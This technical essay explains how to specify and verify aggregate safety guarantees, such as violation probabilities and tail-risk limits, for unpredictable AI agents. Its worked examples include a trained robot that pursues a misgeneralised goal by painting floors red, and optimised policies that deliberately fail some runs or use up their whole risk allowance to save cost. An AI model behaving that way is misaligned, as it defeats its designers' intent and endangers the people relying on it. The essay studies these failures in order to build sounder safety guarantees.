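# Specifying and Verifying Aggregate Safety Guarantees for Agents Whose Single Actions Are Unpredictable

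## Unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes

An aggregate safety guarantee is a limit on how often, or how badly, an agent causes harm over many uses, with no promise about any single action. An agent here is any system that chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that reads email and operates other software. Insurers have long used statements of this form, forecasting next year's claims closely enough to set a premium without knowing which drivers will crash. The theory behind such guarantees comes from probability, control engineering and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines.

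The more familiar kind of safety rule covers every action. For example, a robot arm must never move while the gate is open. Such a rule is easy to write for a machine with few moves but much harder for a language model, since the same sentence may be harmless in one email and ruinous in another. Whether an agent can be called safe when nobody can predict its next action depends largely on why it is unpredictable. The agent may choose partly at random, its workings may be too complex to analyse, or it may be more capable than the person trying to predict it.

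### Randomness and complexity

Language models are random by design. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but in practice its output still varies between identical requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation to the servers. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, whose size changes with the load, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Engineers can remove this effect by fixing the order of addition, but most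 services have not, so the output looks random to a user even when every step of the computation is deterministic.

Agents that take several steps vary in what they do as well as in how they phrase it. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, put 200 questions to agents built on four models, ten times each, and counted the different sequences of searches and look-ups. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded), averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences per ten attempts at the same question. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, recorded 1,140 attempts at 19 office-style tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inputs they gave those tools varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69, and their closing messages matched word for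 word less than 5% of the time.

Much of this variation is harmless. Yagubyan found no significant link between varying inputs and failure, but agents got 90.2% of attempts right where their tool sequences were highly consistent and 61.2% where they were not. Total scores can also stay stable while individual answers change. *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory for language-model agents, reports six runs of a 1,540-question test at temperature 0, in which the best and worst scores differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. Agents can also be consistently wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model, the agent followed nearly the same path every time and reached a wrong answer, although crude name matching in the grading accounts for some of these.

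Complexity can make a system unpredictable even when nothing in it is random. Yampolskiy (2019) cites two results to this effect in *Unpredictability of AI*. The first is Rice's theorem, that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The second is Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that for some processes the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to compute all million steps. Neither result shows that a particular program is unpredictable, and an engineer only needs a method that works for the program at hand. In an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator either, yet people build reliable calculators.

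Irreducibility also limits prediction much less when the question is less detailed. *Prediction* (2010) argues that physics works because physicists seek only approximate answers, even though nobody could predict the path of any one of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in the air of an office beyond a few collisions. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested the idea on cellular automata made of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 possible fixed rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail inside each block, and searched for another rule that would correctly predict the blocks. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example,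 produces patterns that look random, but if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow a much simpler rule whose patterns soon settle down.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's most telling case is rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can and is therefore irreducible. In one coarse description of it, the pattern 01010 may be present at the start and never appears again. They call this trivial, but it has the form a safety guarantee needs, because it rules out a particular event in a system whose detailed behavior nobody can predict without running it. However, they could look for any coarse question with an easy answer, whereas a safety engineer has to start from a particular harm. There may be no easy way to predict that harm, just as they found no coarse description for 16 of the rules.

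### Predicting an agent more capable than its observer

An agent's superior ability seems a deeper obstacle to prediction. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offered a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to pursue its objectives, even knowing its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

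The weak point in the proof is the step from predicting an agent's decisions to being as smart as the agent. A developer can predict what the agent will do by running a second copy with the same inputs and random draws, without becoming any smarter. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, limits the same claim to prediction "without machine aid" and to domains too complicated for perfect play, since anyone can learn to predict a flawless noughts-and-crosses program. The proof's contradiction also follows only if every action is predicted, and the journal version, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), has "All Actions" in its subtitle. Predicting some actions does not require equal skill, since a novice can be fairly sure that a grandmaster will not overlook a mate in one.

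A later restatement, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, replaces "smarter" with "has a better model of its environment" and argues that an observer with a worse model cannot reproduce what follows from a better one. An advantage of this version is that the difficulty grows as agents improve, rather than arising only with superintelligence. But it has the same gap as the earlier version, because an observer who wants to know only whether the agent will delete a database does not need the agent's whole model of the world.

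Yampolskiy never ruled out this more modest sort of prediction. Just before the proof in his 2019 paper, he grants that statistical analysis can still do better than chance, though only to a limited degree. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) made this concession more explicit in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems. They noted that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and allows for imperfect predictions that are precise enough to use. They then asked how much predictability, short of perfection, is sufficient, a question that an aggregate guarantee is meant to answer with a number.

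Greater ability can make the outcome of an agent's actions easier to predict. Arbital's entry *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, because otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they expected it to win, and as they made it stronger, they became more confident of the result and less able to predict its next move.

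Arbital illustrates this more precisely with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in a given position, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast for each move is therefore the same for both players, but the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move is bad news for the observer if Deep Blue makes it, but good news if RandomBlue does. The forecasts can agree while the expected results differ because the observer lacks the computing power to follow every line of play to its end. So even honestly reported probabilities for single actions may leave out what matters most about an agent, which is the combined effect of its actions.

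Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would succeed at its goal, and they knew the goal because they had written it in. Modern agents acquire their goals, if "goal" is the right word, in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. It does the task well, but when given a pot of red paint, it starts painting the floor, because it had learned to seek red ground. An observer could have relied on the robot's competence and still been wrong about what it was competent at. Confidence that an agent will succeed therefore justifies confidence in its safety only if success and safety coincide, which requires separate evidence.

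Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can get such evidence with certainty. They argue that no intelligent system can know for sure how its own deliberation will end before it deliberates. If a simple procedure could predict whether an agent will turn out harmful, the agent could run it on itself and know in advance, so they conclude that no such procedure exists. They accept that this argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions, since people often predict their own choices with fair confidence. But they ask that any probabilistic method come with a provable margin of error, and suspect that none is available.

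One of their reasons is the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics. They take it to mean that anything that controls a system must be about as complex as that system. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that the theorem applies only to optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. That seems right, which leaves the demand for a provable margin as the serious challenge.

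### The five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee for an agent that handles office email might read, "On requests like those customers sent in March, the probability that the agent forwards a confidential file to an outsider during a task is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence." The sentence contains five choices, and a guarantee that omits any of them is incomplete.

Someone has to define the harm precisely enough that two people who read the record of a task would agree on whether it occurred. In this example the harm is a yes-or-no event, the forwarding of a file, but it could also be a loss with a size, such as money or hours of downtime. Someone also has to specify the distribution of situations, which here is the mix of requests that arrived in March. The mix that the agent receives in real use is its operational distribution, and if that drifts away from the March mix, the number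 no longer applies.

The next part of the guarantee is the unit to which the probability applies. It might be one action, one run (a complete sequence of situations and actions, such as a single task or conversation), a year of service, or the whole fleet of copies in use. A violation is a run in which the harm occurs, and the violation probability is the probability that a run from the stated distribution is a violation. The guarantee limits this probability to at most ε, here 1 in 10,000.

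The remaining part is the confidence level 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that the testing procedure yields a false statement because the sample made the agent look safer than it is. It is easy to confuse with ε, which describes the agent itself. A δ of 5% means that testers who used the procedure repeatedly would be wrong at most one time in twenty, not that 5% of runs are harmful. With few runs, the margin of error at high confidence is wide. Mehta derived this margin for how often an agent gives its most common answer, and at 95% confidence it is ±0.43 for ten independent runs and ±0.30 for twenty. If someone can calculate the violation probability exactly from a known model, no sampling takes place and δ is zero.

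### A small model of an agent

Suppose an agent tidies a client's files. At each step the job is open, finished, or ruined, where ruined means the agent has deleted the only copy of something important. While the job is open, the agent can take a quick step or a careful one. A quick step finishes the job with probability 0.50, leaves it open with probability 0.49, and ruins it with probability 0.01. A careful step finishes it with probability 0.20, leaves it open with probability 0.799, and ruins it with probability 0.001.

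This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a choice of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. The agent's policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what it has observed to an action. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state are fixed and depend only on the present state.

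Under the policy "always quick", an open job ends in ruin with some probability x. The next step ruins the job with probability 0.01 and leaves it open with probability 0.49, in which case the probability of ruin is again x. So x = 0.01 + 0.49x, which gives x = 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. The same calculation works for the other policies, including one that tosses a fair coin before every step.

| Policy | Chance of ruin per action | Average actions per run | Chance of ruin per run |
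|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 1.00% | 2.0 | 1.96% |
| Always careful | 0.10% | 5.0 | 0.50% |
| Coin toss | 0.55% | 2.8 | 1.55% |

Nobody can predict whether the coin-tossing agent's next step will be quick or careful, but the violation probability is known exactly. The table also shows that careful steps are ten times safer than quick ones, but a careful run is only about four times safer than a quick run because it takes more steps to finish.

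The next action of a real agent, such as a language model, may depend on everything in the conversation so far, so its "state" would have to include the whole conversation. Nobody can list all such states, let alone know the probabilities of moving between them.

### From one action to a whole fleet

The trap in the table becomes far more serious at scale. Suppose each action causes a violation with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n actions all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one violation is

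1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the chance p that a single action causes a violation is one in a million. Over a thousand actions, the chance of at least one violation is about 0.1%. Over a million it is 63%, because the chance of no violation is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, when n is large. Over a billion actions a violation is almost certain, and the expected number, n times p, is 1,000. The expected number is the same whether or not failures are independent, but the probabilities above assume independence, and failures among copies of one model with a shared flaw would not be independent.

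The conversion matters whenever someone quotes a rate, because a company could truthfully advertise its violations per action, per run or per day. If a run takes 200 actions, a violation rate of one in a million per action becomes about 1 in 5,000 per run, and a company that handles 100,000 runs a day should expect 20 violations daily.

Whether the expected number of harms or the chance of at least one matters more depends on the harm. For misdirected emails it is probably the expected number, since the company can apologise, compensate the people affected and carry on. For a harm that nobody can undo, it is the chance that the harm happens even once, measured over the fleet's entire working life. A 1% chance of disaster over that life is plainly better than a 63% chance, so Yampolskiy's claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where the potential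 impact is existential is too strong. But the improvement is difficult. If the fleet takes a million actions in its life, getting from 63% to 1% means cutting the rate of harm per action about a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred million.

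## Limits on expected cost and on the probability of violation

The simplest aggregate guarantee limits the average harm an agent does per run. A designer gives the agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost that measures harm, such as misdirected emails or minutes of downtime. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost per run at or below a limit d. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name.

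### Why averages are easy to optimise

CMDPs are popular because a computer can solve them as linear programs. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software handles very large ones. Expected cost is a complicated function of a policy's probabilities, because each action changes which states come later. Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* therefore uses occupation measures as the unknowns, which record how often, on average, a run visits each state and takes each action there. The expected cost is then a weighted sum of these counts, with each count weighted by the cost of its action.

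The file-tidying agent described earlier shows how this works. Suppose it should take as few steps as possible while ruining at most 1% of jobs. Let u and v be the average numbers of quick and careful steps in a run. Every step starts from an open job, and a job is open either because the run has just begun or because the last step left it open, so

u + v = 1 + 0.49u + 0.799v.

The chance of ruin, 0.01u + 0.001v, must be at most 0.01 to meet the limit. The smallest possible u + v under these two conditions is 3.9 steps, with u = 0.67 and v = 3.27. Dividing each count by the total gives the probability of each kind of step, so the policy chooses a quick step at random 17% of the time. An always-careful agent needs 5.0 steps, and an always-quick one breaks the limit. The best policy that depends only on the present state is therefore random, which makes the safety limit a reason for the agent's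 next action to be unpredictable.

Expected-cost limits remain common in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a robot to stay within the limit in every training episode, before anyone has an accurate model of how it moves. The method draws many plausible models of the robot's dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough under each of them.

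However, a policy that occasionally causes a disaster can have the same expected cost as one that never does. Suppose policy A has a total cost of 1 in every run, while policy B has a total cost of 0 in 99% of runs and 100 in the other 1%. Both have an expected cost of 1, so either both meet a given limit on expected cost or neither does. But if a total cost above 2 counts as a violation, A never has a violation, while B has one in 1% of runs.

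A low enough expected cost does rule out frequent violations. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality says that the probability of a run costing more than d is at most the expected cost divided by d, because such runs contribute at least d times their probability to the average. A designer can therefore keep the violation probability below ε by holding the expected cost to εd. But with d = 2 and ε = 0.01 that limit is 0.02, and policy A never commits a violation even though its expected cost is fifty times as high.

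### Limiting the probability itself

A chance constraint requires a stated condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) introduced the idea in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* to schedule heating-oil production when demand depends on the weather, and Charnes and Cooper (1959) turned it into a general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recalled how chance-constrained programming came about. They had first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but the solution assumed a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not suit the weather. Their client, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had a policy of meeting all demand but had failed to do so several times. So they looked for a way to state a policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but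 not all, the time".

Some chance constraints are easy to handle because they can be rewritten as constraints that don't involve probability. For example, requiring that stocks cover demand with probability at least 99% is the same as requiring stocks at least as large as the 99th percentile of demand, which is a fixed number. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, studied when such a translation exists.

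For an agent, the constraint applies to the total cost of a run:

P(total cost ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε.

With d = 2, policy A satisfies this for every ε, while policy B satisfies it only if ε is at least 0.01. The difference from a CMDP disappears when the harm is a yes-or-no event that can happen at most once per run, like deleting the only copy of a file. The expected number of deletions then equals the probability of a deletion, so the linear program for the tidying agent was already enforcing a chance constraint.

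### Per step or per run

A designer can apply a chance constraint to each step or to the whole run. Because small risks per action add up, as shown earlier, a limit on each step is much weaker than the same limit on a long run. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that per-step limits are popular for systems that run indefinitely, since under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero. They argue that for a task with an end, it generally makes more sense to guarantee safety over the whole run.

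The usual way to relate the two limits is through the union bound, or Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. A designer who accepts an ε of 0.01 over 1,000 steps can allow each step a violation probability of 0.00001, and the run will stay within the limit however the steps depend on each other. Control engineers still use this method, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026). The sum of the per-step probabilities is also the expected number of unsafe steps, so the bound lets a designer replace the chance constraint with an expected-cost limit, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

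The replacement is stricter than the original, sometimes by a lot. If unsafe steps are independent, the difference is tiny, since 1,000 steps at 0.00001 each give a bound of 0.01 and a true probability of 0.00995. But *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that the bound neglects correlations. Suppose a robot that strays into a forbidden area stays there for 100 steps. Each such run counts as 100 unsafe steps, so the bound allows only 1 run in 10,000 to stray when the designer would have accepted 1 in 100. Schmid and colleagues add that the problem is worst over long runs.

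Dividing ε equally among the steps can waste more of it. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) improves on the equal split by allocating none of ε to constraints that the chosen route makes irrelevant. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), Ono, Williams and Blackmore let the optimiser choose how to divide ε, which they call risk allocation. A racing car, for instance, should take its risks where they save the most time.

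A risk budget limits the total probability of violation only if the controller keeps track of the risk it has already taken. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives the example of a car that must take two curves with a total crash probability of at most 0.1. The best plan uses the whole budget on the first curve, at a speed of 100, and slows to 70 for the second. But many controllers make a new plan after every step. If the car survives the first curve, such a controller resets the budget to 0.1 and takes the second curve at 90. The total probability of a crash is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly twice the limit, even though each plan stayed within it.

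### Why chance constraints are harder to optimise

Approximations like the union bound are popular partly because the exact constraint is usually not convex, meaning that a blend of two acceptable options may be unacceptable. Many optimisation methods depend on convexity, because without it a search that makes only small improvements can get stuck far from the best option.

For example, an oil company might have 10 tonnes to store in two depots, one in the north and one in the south. In 1% of winters the north needs 10 tonnes, in another 1% the south does, and otherwise neither needs any. Storing everything in one depot fails in 1% of winters, whichever depot it is. An even split fails in 2%, because 5 tonnes is too little for either. A limit of ε = 0.01 on the probability of failure therefore allows the company to use either depot alone but not to split the oil evenly between them.

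Occupation measures are also no longer enough. For example, one agent might incur a cost of 1 at exactly one of two steps, chosen at random, while another incurs it at both steps in half of its runs and at neither in the rest. Each agent incurs a cost half the time at each step, so their average counts are identical. But with d = 1, the first agent never commits a violation, while the second does in half of its runs.

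Randomness helps here too. If the oil company tosses a coin each autumn to decide which depot to fill, it still fails in only 1% of winters. Schmid and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent may pick at random between complete policies at the start of a run, the achievable combinations of cost and safety form a convex set, and an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic ones. Their algorithm adds one bit to the state to record whether the run has already been unsafe. It then sets a penalty for violations, finds the best policy under that penalty by working backwards from the last step, and adjusts the penalty until enough runs are safe.

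### Tracking the remaining budget

One bit is enough when a run is either safe or unsafe at each step, but when costs add up, the state must also include how much of the budget d is left. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) builds a method on this idea for unknown transition probabilities.

They first make the problem finite. A cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1, so costs after some horizon H are negligible. They measure the budget in small whole units, rounding it down and every cost up, so rounding can make a safe policy look unsafe but never the reverse. The enlarged state contains the original state s, the remaining budget b and the step number h.

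The method then computes the violation probability q backwards. At step H, q is 1 if the budget is below zero and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step it is the average of the values that could come next:

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − cost, h + 1),

where a is the action the policy takes and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Suppose a run has three steps, each step costs 1 with probability 0.1, and the budget is 1, so a total cost of 2 or more is a violation. With one step left, the probability of violation is 0.1 if the remaining budget is 0, and 0 if it is 1. With two steps left, these probabilities are 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01. At the start of the run, the probability is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028.

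In practice, nobody would know that the 0.1 was exactly right. Lu and Yi assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, and draw n next states for each pair. They then construct a set of plausible distributions around the observed frequencies, including some that give positive probability to outcomes the sample never produced, which matters when the harmful outcome is rare. At every backward step, the method uses whichever plausible distribution makes the violation probability highest. If plausible values in the example went up to 0.12, the bound would be 0.040 instead of 0.028.

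With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true distributions lie inside their sets, and the bound then holds for every policy at once, including one that the optimiser selected using the data. Simpler tests are unreliable for such a policy because an optimiser that compares many policies on one sample tends to select one that looks safer in that sample than it is.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total number of samples the method needs is

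|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³g²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and g is how much reward the designer is willing to give up compared with the best policy whose violation probability is at most ε − ρ. Lu and Yi also proved that no method can use fewer samples in the worst case, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The margin ρ cannot be larger than ε, so the number of samples given by the formula grows quickly as the limit tightens. For an ε of one in a million, the second term alone gives more than a trillion samples for every state-action pair. Fewer samples may be enough to certify a limit on rarer violations, because the hard cases in the proof of the lower bound have violation probabilities above 20%.

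The assumptions are a bigger obstacle. The method requires a finite number of states and actions, and each action may lead to only a limited number of next states. It also relies on a planning oracle, a hypothetical solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those the bound accepts. Lu and Yi showed that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard for deterministic policies, even when the transitions are known and involve no chance. This means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Their proof shows that an exact planner could also solve the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. Each item's value becomes a reward, its weight becomes a cost, and the weight limit becomes the budget. A language model whose state is an entire conversation has neither the list of states nor the oracle.

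A second algorithm in the same paper avoids listing the states. It trains a policy on sampled runs, then tests the policy on new ones and accepts it only if the measured violation rate plus a margin is below ε. In one experiment with an ε of 0.13, the test used 602,267 new runs and gave an estimated violation rate of 0.1262, with an upper bound of 0.1279. The guarantee depends only on the test, so it holds even if the training went badly.

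The experiments with the first algorithm show how much reward can be lost by limiting expected cost. In a made-up problem with eight decision points and the same ε of 0.13, the algorithm returned no policy with 1,000 samples per state and action, but every policy it returned at larger sample sizes was truly safe. At eight million samples, it earned an average of 4.40, almost the best possible. A baseline that held the expected cost to εd, as in Markov's inequality, earned 3.91. The advantage was much smaller for controlling a battery in a simulated power grid, where the algorithm earned 4.464 and the baseline at most 4.455. The limits in both experiments were also very loose by the standards of serious harm, since the grid experiment allowed overloads in 15% of runs.

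### A sufficient condition from the mean and variance

Markov's inequality uses only the mean of the cost. Cantelli's inequality also uses the standard deviation σ, and it still makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a cost C has mean μ, then for any λ > 0

P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

To prove it, take any u ≥ 0. If C − μ is at least λ, then (C − μ + u)² is at least (λ + u)². The average of (C − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so by Markov's inequality the probability that C − μ is at least λ is at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)². This bound is smallest at u = σ²/λ, where it equals σ²/(σ² + λ²).

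Setting λ = d − μ turns this into a test for a chance constraint. The violation probability is at most ε if σ² ≤ ε(σ² + (d − μ)²), which rearranges to

μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ d.

The mean must therefore be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit for an ε of 0.02, and about 1,000 for an ε of one in a million. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2 and 5 would be enough. Policy A passes the test with d = 2 because its standard deviation is zero. Policy B has a standard deviation of about 9.95. With an ε of 0.01, it passes only if d is at least 100, although it meets the chance constraint at d = 2.

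*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses this condition in a training method called Canary. Counting violations directly gives a noisy signal when ε is small, since at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 runs contains only about one violation. Estimating the mean and variance uses every run that incurs any cost. The paper compares Canary with several other methods on three simulated tasks, with an ε of 0.02 and 30 separate trainings per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a limited battery; in PointGoal, a robot must avoid hazards on the way to a target; and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. The table gives the average violation probability and then the reward, both over the second half of training.

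| Task | PPO (no constraint) | CPO (counts violations) | CVaR-CPO (limits the average of the worst cases) | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69.4%; 1,321 | 3.0%; 203 | 3.8%; 123 | 0.2%; 81 |
| PointGoal | 51.2%; 69.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 1.1%; 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 30.8%; 1.00 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on all three tasks, and it met the 2% limit in 30, 26 and 26 of the 30 training runs per task. But it got less reward than CVaR-CPO on each task, and CVaR-CPO met the limit just as often on PointGoal.

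Canary's safety on two of the tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal, was also measured rather than proved. In all 60 trainings on these tasks, the policies on average failed the Cantelli condition, and most kept the violation probability under 2% only because the condition is stricter than necessary. Assuming a normal distribution would have understated that probability by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt and thirty thousand on PointGoal.

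Canary's advantage depends on costs building up gradually, as battery use does, so that ordinary runs show how close the agent is to the limit. An agent that leaks a confidential file may have incurred no cost before the leak. In that case, the mean and variance of the cost are as hard to estimate as the violation rate.

### What an optimiser does with the allowance

An optimiser tends to use all of ε when that improves performance, even if the designer meant ε as the worst tolerable case and expected the agent to do better. The tidying agent could have kept its chance of ruin to 0.5%, but the linear program's solution set it at exactly 1% because that saved steps. The optimisation also determines where violations occur, and they tend to occur where acting safely hurts performance. Schmid and colleagues warned in 2023 that when every safe action hurts performance, the optimal policy may favour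 actions that are likely to be unsafe.

An agent that minimizes expected cost under a limit on the probability of violation may fail on purpose in some runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two options. The first is free but always unsafe, and the second costs 1 and is safe half the time. If at least 25% of runs must be safe, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to toss a coin between them, which means failing on purpose in half of the runs. Always choosing the second option would double both the expected cost and the proportion of safe runs. In a larger simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely at least 60% of the time. Under the policy produced by the standard method, the robot sometimes gave up to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route.

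Their remedy is to minimise the cost of safe runs only, on the grounds that the fuel an aircraft saved before crashing doesn't matter. With this objective, the average cost of the robot's successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The change removes the reward for failing on purpose, but it adds none for being safer than required. In the example with two choices, the new objective rates tossing the coin and always trying equally.

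A chance constraint also doesn't account for how bad a violation is. Whether policy B's bad runs cost 3 or a million each, its violation probability at d = 2 is 1%. Its expected cost would rise from 0.03 to 10,000, so a designer may want to limit both. Similarly, once a run exceeds its budget, it already counts as a violation, and the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage in that run.

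Critics noticed early that this was a poor fit for many real decisions. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compared the method with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner also models what happens after a shortfall and what it costs to put right. It judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The heating-oil problem left out these costs from the start. When Standard Oil ran short, someone outside the company had to take extraordinary measures, and the constraint limited only how often that happened.

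## Measures of how bad the worst outcomes are

A designer who cares how bad violations are, as well as how often they happen, can instead limit a tail-risk measure, a single number that summarises the worst part of a distribution of losses. Banks use such measures to decide how much capital to hold against bad years, and researchers have used them to train agents.

### Three measures of a loss

Let C be the total loss in a run. The 99% value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number v for which P(C ≤ v) is at least 0.99. Requiring the VaR to be at most d is the same as imposing a chance constraint with ε = 0.01, so it also ignores how far losses exceed d. Policy B from the previous section has a 99% VaR of 0 whether it loses 100 or a million in its worst 1% of runs. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, call VaR the industry standard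 but warn that it can miss very large losses above its threshold.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which banks also call expected shortfall, is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. For the 99% CVaR, α is 0.01. Policy B loses 100 in each of its worst 1% of runs, so its 99% CVaR is 100. If it lost a million in each of those runs, its 99% CVaR would be a million.

CVaR must be defined carefully when many runs have the same loss. If policy B lost 100 in only 0.5% of runs, half of its worst 1% would lose 100 and the other half nothing, giving a CVaR of 50. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist's *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* describes CVaR as a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it, and here each has a weight of one half. A common shorthand, the mean of all losses at or above the VaR, is wrong in such cases. The original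 policy B has a VaR of 0, and every run loses at least that much, so the shorthand gives the policy's overall mean loss, which is 1.

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula that avoids this problem:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(C − η, 0)] }.

Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > η)/α times as much. Raising η therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction α of runs lose more than η, so the sum is smallest when η equals the VaR. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst runs exceed the VaR. For a fixed η the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, so an optimiser can adjust η and the policy together without first identifying the worst runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, showed that linear programming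 makes many large calculations of this kind practical.

Entropic risk takes every loss into account but gives large ones exponentially more weight:

entropic risk = (1/θ) × log E[exp(θC)].

The positive number θ sets how much weight large losses get. Entropic risk is close to the mean loss when θ is near 0 and approaches the worst possible loss as θ grows. Policy A, which loses 1 in every run, has an entropic risk of 1 for any θ. Policy B's entropic risk is 1.7 at θ = 0.01, 54 at θ = 0.1 and 95 at θ = 1.

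*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) explains that a limit on entropic risk also implies a chance constraint. The quantity exp(θ(C − d)) is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever C exceeds d, so its mean is at least the violation probability. That mean is at most ε exactly when the entropic risk is at least log(1/ε)/θ below d, so keeping the risk that low also keeps the violation probability at or below ε. With θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the required margin is about 46.

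### Adding risks together

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four axioms for a measure of risk, and called a measure coherent if it satisfies them all. The axioms are stated here in terms of losses. Monotonicity means that if one activity never loses more than another, its risk is no higher. Translation invariance means that adding a guaranteed loss of m raises the risk by m. Positive homogeneity means that multiplying every loss by a positive factor multiplies the risk by the same factor. Subadditivity means that the risk of two activities together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

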